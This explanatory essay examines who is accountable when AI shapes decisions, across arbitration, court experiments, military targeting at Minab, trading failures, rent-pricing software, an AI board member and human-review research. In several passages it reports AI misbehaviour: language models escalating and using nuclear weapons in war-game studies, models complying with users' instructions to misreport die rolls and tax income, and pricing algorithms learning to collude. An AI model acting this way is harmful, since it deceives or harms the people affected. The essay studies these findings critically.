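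Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and files a claim, and the other party has ten business days to respond. Both then submit their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises these, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator has not properly understood their case, and this step gives them a way to check, which few human judges offer.

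The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the AI selected from the association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite the draft. The signed award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

*AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's page promoting the service, describes the awards as "100% human judgment", but under the rules the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". That makes the AI's draft the default, as in Nevada's unemployment appeals. The $2,500 has to cover both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. Even if all of it went to the arbitrator, it would buy about six hours at $400 an hour, which is enough to check a simple case but not to redo a complicated one.

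The parties never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the key issues, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator checked or whether he or she changed anything. The association could release the draft with the final award, but the losing party could then attack any differences between the two.

The losing party can demand little. It gets brief reasons and a named arbitrator, who the association says remains accountable. But the parties agree that they cannot hold the arbitrator liable or call the arbitrator to testify in court. After the award, the arbitrator may correct a typing error or a miscalculation but cannot reconsider who should have won. In Bovens's terms, the arbitrator explains the decision once, and no forum can then question the arbitrator about it.

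American courts overturn even ordinary arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or evident bias, so AI hasn't taken away an appeal that people used to have. But it has made the written reasons a less trustworthy record of the arbitrator's thinking, because a busy arbitrator may have accepted a draft written by software.

The parties have a strong protection at the start, because a case they had agreed by contract to bring to the association goes to traditional arbitration if the respondent doesn't agree to use the AI. They can also choose a non-binding award. The association promises that using the AI will make decisions 20% to 25% faster and save at least 35%, but these are its own early figures for a service it sells.

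### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Courts, unlike arbitrators, bind people who never agreed to appear before them. Even so, a majority of U.S. federal judges say in surveys that they use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

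Other judges are uneasy. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a district judge who had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in a Texas election law case. The court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The court added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource that judgement.

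Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have tested how AI would judge whole cases by giving models the same materials that other researchers had given to real judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal based on a real war crimes trial, in versions that varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether he seemed likeable. The 31 federal judges in the original experiment gave precedent little weight and were more lenient towards the likeable defendant. Law students and GPT-4o tended to follow precedent and were not swayed by how likeable the defendant seemed.

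War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, next used a car accident case. A passenger was badly hurt, and the court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

In half of the versions the case was in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place of the accident. In the other half it was in South Dakota, whose looser standard picks whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived. The versions also differed in which roles Kansas and Nebraska played and in which of the two people deserved more sympathy, making eight versions in all.

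In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide this case. The results were at best weak evidence that the law affected the outcome. The judges reached the legally expected result 52% of the time. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times through GPT-5, which reached the expected result in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Sympathy made no significant difference to the judges or the models.

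GPT-5 does not seem to have memorized the answers in training. When Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from, it could not identify the source and several times wrongly named the law professor Cass Sunstein. Older models did worse. GPT-4.1 chose the state where the parties lived every time, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one.

### Why a perfect score does not settle the matter

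The gap between 100% and 52% overstates how badly the judges did. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. It tells courts to weigh several connections, including where the injury happened, so a judge who applied the law of the place where the accident happened may have exercised judgement rather than made a mistake. The judges did much better under Wyoming's fixed rule, giving the expected answer about 77% of the time on average across the four Wyoming versions, compared with about 45% across the four South Dakota versions. They still got about one in four wrong under a clear rule, but they had no clerks and less time than they would spend on a real case.

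Many of the judges also seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% of them applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. They may have thought it unjust for a woman with disfiguring injuries to lose two thirds of her compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, shortly after the experiment, so the judges who avoided the cap misapplied the law at the time but anticipated how it would change.

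Legal scholars call strict rule-following formalism. The rival view, legal realism, holds that judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and some realists think the law needs them to. Posner and Saran do not conclude that machines should judge, because if human departures from the rules help the law develop and keep the public's support, a perfectly formalist machine might damage the legal system without making any errors. Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", since the students had followed precedent better than the judges.

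The experiment also tested an unusually well-defined part of judging. Another judge had already established the facts, and the right answer was fixed in advance so that the researchers could score responses against it. Trial judges spend much of their time deciding which witness to believe, and those decisions can't be checked against a known answer.

One of Posner's objections to AI judges is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. This is true, but his own research suggests that it is also true of human judges. Most of the judges who avoided the cap did not mention it in their opinions, so the injured woman's opponent would have received an opinion that left out the reason he probably lost. A stronger objection is that judges belong to a system of appeals, appointments and political pressure that would be hard to recreate for a machine. A higher court can reverse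 a judge who hides her motives, and voters can elect a president who appoints a different sort of judge. Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

### Can a correct ruling lack authority?

A ruling has authority if the loser has a reason to obey it while still believing that it is wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't give the loser that reason, because the loser disputes that the ruling is accurate. Suppose GPT-5 correctly applies Kansas law and the injured passenger loses $500,000. She thinks Nebraska law should apply because she and the driver both lived there. If nobody with the power to change the ruling will listen to her, her only reason to accept it is the system's record of 200 correct results out of 200. That record is a good reason to expect the system to be right, but it doesn't show that anyone considered her argument.

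For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents and found that their willingness to accept legal authority depended heavily on whether they thought its procedures were fair, and less on whether they had won. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, similarly argues that any computer can produce an interpretation of a legal text, but "something more" is needed to make it a legitimate legal act. The article adds that supporters of language models have not plausibly explained what that is.

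Contestability also has a practical benefit, because it allows the law to change. Kansas got rid of its cap because an injured plaintiff challenged it and a court changed its mind. A system that allowed no appeals would have correctly applied the existing law and kept the cap indefinitely.

Supporters reply that many people now get no ruling at all. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) argues for automated arbitration on the grounds that it is predictable, efficient and very cheap. For example, a plasterer who is owed $15,000 by a builder may write off the debt because a lawsuit could easily cost her more than that. Under the association's rules, a straightforward case would cost her $2,500 and take about nine weeks, plus the time allowed for comments. She would probably accept the risk of an occasional mistake to get a decision she can afford. Consistent rulings would also help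 her, because a builder who expects to lose has a reason to pay before she files.

This reply succeeds when the parties choose the system and can refuse it. It is much weaker when a government imposes the decision, or when one side wrote the contract and the other had to sign it to get work. It also depends on the alternative staying as it is. If a government underfunds its courts until people wait years for a hearing, an AI ruling will look good by comparison, but hiring more judges might be better.

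### Language models in simulated crises

States in a crisis have no common judge they must obey, and neither side can inspect the advice the other is getting. Researchers have used war games to see how language models would behave as leaders or advisers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional countries. All five models they tested showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons.

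Kenneth Payne of King's College London repeated the exercise with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against one another, choosing each turn from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in or withdrew, however badly it was losing. Threats led to retaliation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

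These results are poor evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models may well have treated the crises as fiction, and the designer decided which actions were available. No human players faced the same crises, so the 95% can't be compared with human behavior. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare older models with 214 national security experts, in an imaginary conflict between the United States and China. They found broad agreement overall but significant differences in particular actions. More capable models have since replaced all the models used in these studies.

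The effect of the deadline is more troubling than the nuclear count, because real crises have deadlines. A minister who had tested a model without a deadline could get very different advice from it when an ultimatum was about to expire, and would have little time to find out why.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

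The American military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and strike planning in one program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, officers click, drag and drop to plan an attack, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. The military used Anthropic's model Claude alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

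CNN found that the building had been a school since at least 2016 but that a military intelligence database still listed it as a military site, according to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. Semafor points out that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new images. Officials also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which drew on Los Angeles Times reporting.

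Press reports differ on how much to blame AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology, and Semafor's sources agreed. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised the investigation, but its headline overstates it, since AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon had published nothing.

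These accounts can be reconciled. People had failed to update the database, so Maven could have recommended the school without misreading any images. But when planning takes minutes, analysts lose time they might have used to look at a recent photograph. The most widely quoted figures on accuracy at identifying objects, roughly 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts according to Air Force Times, have little bearing on this. They date from 2024 or earlier and concern recognising things in images, while the known failure at Minab was an old label that nobody checked. More automation might have helped, since software could have compared the target list with public maps and flagged the school for a person to check.

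Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, also insisted that humans had approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. If so, there is a person to question. But an officer who approved the target using the same outdated record may have had little chance to catch the error, and could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure that began elsewhere.

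Questioning anyone about the strike has proved difficult. On 7 March President Donald Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried it out, while his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said it was under investigation. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile hitting a site beside the school, according to ProPublica. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit. The AP reported in July that the government had still not directly accepted blame.

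The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which had run the operation. The Californian television station KEYT reported that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

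The Pentagon has not given Congress the report, and software did not cause that silence. Congress is the kind of forum Bovens describes, with the authority to question the military and the power to cut its budget, and the people who could answer its questions are known to their superiors. The parents in Minab have no comparable forum in the United States, because American courts generally dismiss claims for deaths in combat.

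## Who answers when AI makes decisions for firms and markets?

Congress has waited months for the Pentagon's report on Minab, but companies find it harder to keep quiet about a bad decision because courts, regulators and investors can all demand an explanation. When software makes the decision, these pressures still work fairly well if a mistake costs the company money, but much less well if the company profits and others bear the harm.

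### How companies answer for their decisions

Under company law, directors owe the company loyalty and reasonable care. They can delegate work to managers or machines, but they must still supervise it. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, have held since 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system that alerts them to serious problems. A board that bought trading software and never asked how anyone would notice a fault could breach this duty. Directors rarely have to pay, though, because a claimant must show bad faith rather than just poor judgement.

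A company is also liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. Software is not a legal person, so courts generally treat its actions as those of the company using it. If a supermarket's tills overcharge customers, the supermarket owes refunds, whoever programmed the tills. This liability still applies when the work is automated because nobody has to prove what anyone was thinking. But fraud, which requires intent, and price fixing, which requires an agreement, are harder to prove when no employee chose the particular statement or price.

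Regulators can inspect a company's records and fine it even if no victim sues. The owners bear the company's losses, so they have a good reason to ask the directors what happened. Customers have less power. They can shop elsewhere, but they have little right to an explanation outside a few areas, such as credit scoring in the European Union.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms have the longest experience of letting software act without approval for each decision. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, traced the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), starting with code that Knight had stopped using nine years before the loss.

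Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would not stop if it ran.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code onto one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight didn't require one to.

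At about 8 a.m. on the day the scheme began, an internal system at Knight started emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch activated Power Peg, which kept trading after customers' orders were complete. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

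Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block further orders. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system, so the router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

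### Did trading rules restore accountability?

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. Since 2011 it had required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached the market, and to block any that looked erroneous or exceeded the firm's capital limits. Each broker's chief executive also had to certify every year that the controls complied. Knight's chief executive signed his certificate in March 2012 without noticing that it mentioned only "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, yet Knight's reviews never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

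The SEC charged the firm and no individuals. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU's *Defendant Name*, an entry in a database of securities cases. Its trading loss was nearly 40 times as large, and within days it had to give outside investors most of the company in return for $400 million. The public got a detailed explanation, but the certificates did not make senior managers answerable as they were supposed to.

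Circuit breakers halt trading after a sharp price move, to limit damage before anyone knows the cause. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of 1987. All trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and the market closes for the day at 20%. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators added halts for individual shares. But these rules respond to prices, not to faulty orders. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so it was unlikely to move the whole index far. A halt triggered by a 10% move would probably have missed most of the 154 stocks too. Since 2018 the European Union has also required trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, which would have suited Knight's problem better.

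Britain has gone furthest in naming responsible people. Since 2016, every senior manager of a bank has needed a written statement of the areas they answer for, and regulators can fine managers who don't take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready. Overseeing that supplier was his job, so he couldn't plead that the software was too complicated or that another company ran it.

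Of these rules, automatic checks prevent the most losses, but naming managers does more for accountability than any other. Naming a manager is fair only if that person has the power to delay a launch or switch the system off. Otherwise, the manager becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### How pricing software can raise rents

Knight's software hurt Knight. Pricing software can make its users richer, and then neither they nor their shareholders have a reason to complain.

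Suppose two landlords own neighbouring apartment buildings, and each lets 90 flats at $1,500 a month, for an income of $135,000. If one landlord alone raises the rent to $1,650, some of her tenants move next door, so she lets only 75 flats and earns $123,750. If both raise it, tenants have fewer places to go, so each landlord lets 85 flats and earns $140,250. Neither would risk raising the rent first. But if both use the same software, which has data from both buildings' private leases, it can recommend $1,650 to each of them on the same morning. The landlords then earn more and the tenants pay more, even though the landlords may never have met.

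Competition law bans agreements to fix prices, so a court would have to decide whether firms that knowingly use the same service as their rivals have made such an agreement. Learning algorithms may coordinate prices even without a shared supplier. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), separate pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high and to punish each other's price cuts, although no one had told them to and nothing resembling an agreement existed.

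The main test of the law has been the litigation against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. From late 2022, renters sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude. In October 2026 a court filing confirmed that a federal court in Tennessee had approved the settlements (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The fund is $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies agreed to change their practices but deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

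Public authorities have brought their own cases. In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would stop the company's software from using rivals' current private data to recommend rents. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two other landlords agreed to pay the District of Columbia $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

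These sums are small if the allegations are true. White House economists estimated in December 2024 that such software had cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023 alone, more than ten times the renters' fund, which covers seven years. The estimate depends on what rents would have been without the software, which nobody can observe. Renters got money and a promise of different behaviour. But because the companies settled, no court tested the estimate or ruled on whether shared software can itself amount to price fixing, and landlords never had to justify particular rents.

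### Do AI "board members" have a vote?

Software may also take part in the decisions of company boards. Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that controls Kazakhstan's national railway, its uranium producer and much of its oil and gas, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent member of its board "with voting rights". SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

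Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists the AI system SKAI as a director, elected on 26 September 2025, and records it as taking part in six of the seven remaining meetings that year. The board decides by simple majority. It had six human members for most of that autumn, so SKAI could in theory have broken a tie. The attendance table doesn't show how anyone voted.

That vote may not be valid under Kazakh law. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that only a natural person may be a director of a joint-stock company, and that directors may not delegate their functions. In reply to a shareholders' association, the fund said that under a separate law the government, its sole shareholder, elects the board. Ospanov answers that this law determines who chooses the directors but does not change who may serve as one.

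He also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes without meeting. The question has almost certainly come up already, because the board met in person only five times in 2025. At least two of the seven meetings after SKAI's election therefore used absentee voting, and SKAI took part in at least one of those. Someone, not necessarily a director, must have handled its ballot.

The fund's descriptions of SKAI's role vary. According to Ospanov, it told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a member. In practice SKAI is probably an adviser with a board seat. An Abu Dhabi investment company gave a similar system the more accurate title of board observer.

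In November 2026 anti-corruption investigators detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had called SKAI's arrival a "quantum leap". Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that the president ordered a review of the managers' performance and installed a new chief executive on 1 December. Nobody has linked SKAI to the suspected offence. But when something goes wrong, Kazakhstan can detain, sue or dismiss the board's human members, and none of those measures would punish SKAI. If SKAI's vote counts, one of the board's eight members can influence decisions without any personal risk.

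### Who is bound when software buys things?

Consumers face a similar question when an AI agent shops for them. American law answered much of it before such agents existed. Nearly every state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. Suppose a man tells his agent to book a flight to Portland, meaning Oregon, and it buys a non-refundable ticket to Portland, Maine. He is probably bound, since the airline couldn't have known which Portland he meant. The same law lets people cancel some mistaken purchases if the seller's software gave them no chance to correct the error, but here the buyer's own software made the mistake. He could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, though the developer's terms of service may well rule that out.

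In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let software belonging to a trading firm, B2C2, sell one digital currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's argument depended on whether B2C2 had known about the mistake, but only B2C2's software had been active at the time. Singapore's highest court therefore looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. In 2020 a majority of the judges found that he hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake, and B2C2 won.

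Looking to the programmer for intent made sense for a program with fixed rules. This would help less with an AI agent, because its developer can't foresee most of the deals it will make. The user's instructions would be better evidence of intent.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

People may choose vague instructions because they reveal so little. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

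| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose the number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly honest or dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

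A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort people feel when they cheat. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" knows that this is lying, but turning a dial towards profit lets people avoid thinking about how the program will make that profit.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Participants counted as honest only if they chose the most accurate of the dial's seven settings, which a person turning the dial at random would do one time in seven, or 14%. The main findings still held when the researchers measured the size of the lies instead, and when they relabelled the dial. The researchers were surprised that dishonesty also rose among people who had to write out every rule, and the dial can't have caused that rise.

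In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. Across this die-roll experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people who were asked to cheat fully complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. General reminders about honesty did little to stop three of the four models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions worked best, but a company would need a different ban for every task.

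These experiments can't show how often real firms cheat. The participants stood to gain 25 cents at most and had no colleagues, auditors or careers to worry about. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. But the findings about people don't go out of date in the same way, and companies often give instructions that, like the dial, set a goal without asking for deception. A manager might tell a system to raise revenue by 5%, for example. Delegation may also remove a safeguard, since a firm that wanted to deceive its customers once needed employees to do it, and some would have refused.

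### Will firms monitor their own software?

There is a good case that markets will handle much of this themselves, because companies lose money when their software makes mistakes and can replace a bad system without waiting for new legislation. A few minutes of a second technician's time would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars. Few government agencies have such an incentive, because when they wrongly refuse benefits, the claimants bear most of the cost.

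Logs can also make fraud easier to prove. The SEC could count the emails Knight ignored and identify the server that the technician missed. Pricing software can record every rent it recommends and whether the landlord accepted it, while two landlords who fix rents in person may leave no record. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

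But the prospect of losses didn't make Knight careful enough. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send erroneous orders too, and ten months later the router sent them.

A firm has no incentive to fix a fault that makes it money. A landlord whose software charges too much sees only rising income, and tenants can't tell what their rent would otherwise have been. Logs don't fully solve this, because an instruction to maximise revenue is legal and proves little about intent. Outsiders also need the power to obtain the logs. The SEC requires brokers to keep a written description of their trading controls, which SEC staff can inspect before anything goes wrong. Landlords have generally had no such duty, so renters had to sue to find out how the software set their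 rents.

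## Does a human reviewer keep a decision accountable?

The most common safeguard on a company's or an agency's software is a human in the loop, a person who checks its output. This gives a court or regulator somebody to question. But the reviewer also has to catch mistakes, and people have long been known to do this kind of checking badly.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Experiments had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can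 monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Bainbridge's deeper objection was that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The computer could work at a pace and by methods the operator can follow, but that would give up some of its benefit.

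### What oversight policies assume

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a restriction an agency can get around by having a clerk approve every decision. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to override the software. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

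Green first finds that little evidence supports these policies, because most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites the poor record of American judges who override risk scores. One encouraging exception was Allegheny County, where child welfare staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors.

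Green also finds that promising human review makes faulty systems easier to adopt and shifts blame from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, acknowledged flaws in the COMPAS risk score but let judges use it in sentencing, reasoning that they would exercise discretion. Green would require agencies to show that human review works before they adopt a system.

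In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise an experiment in which they found both effects on a small scale. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict strangers' results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and knew the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate as it stood, and 73% when they could adjust it.

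The adjustments made the estimates less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates alone. Students were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, even though large errors are where a safeguard matters most. Even so, those who could adjust the estimates felt more confident in their predictions. The experiment was a hard test for human review, because the students had only a short profile and were unlikely to have information that the model lacked.

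### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose an agency's system gets 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer checks every case and catches half of the errors, which leaves 10. But she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 20 new errors and raises the total from 20 to about 30. At that catch rate, she reduces errors only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 10 correct decisions, or about 1% of them.

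The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system. If the system got 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, she would catch 100 of those errors and wrongly change 16 of the 800 correct decisions, cutting the number of errors from 200 to 116. Upgrading an agency's software can therefore make a helpful reviewer harmful, even if she works as well as before.

This count treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. If all 1,000 decisions were refusals, she would save ten people from losing money they were owed, while about twenty others would get money they weren't entitled to. An agency might reasonably accept that trade-off.

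Her accuracy also depends on how long she has. Clearing 300 cases in a seven-hour day leaves 84 seconds for each, with no breaks. Hurried reviewers can miss errors even without AI. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and in Los Angeles, court attorneys check these requests against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 requests that the court had granted, with files averaging about 55 pages. In 4% of them the creditor should have got nothing, and in another 10% it should have got less.

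### Who is better alone, the person or the system?

The arithmetic suggests that review helps when the reviewer is good compared with the system, and experiments suggest the same. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of people alone or AI alone.

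This average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's by 0.54. One research team tested both situations with the same design. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

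Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents found and coded the studies with only small human checks, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. But the two sets of studies hardly overlap, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the problem persists with generative AI.

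Supporters of human review can fairly point out that an agency often can't remove the person, for legal or ethical reasons. Its choice is then between officials with AI and officials without it, and on average officials should do better with it. But the agency can't assume that the official makes the AI's decisions more accurate, and as systems improve, more government work will come to resemble the hotel reviews.

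### Ignoring good advice

Officials can reject good output, although most policies focus on the risk that they will accept bad output. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after dismissing correct information from the ship's combat system.

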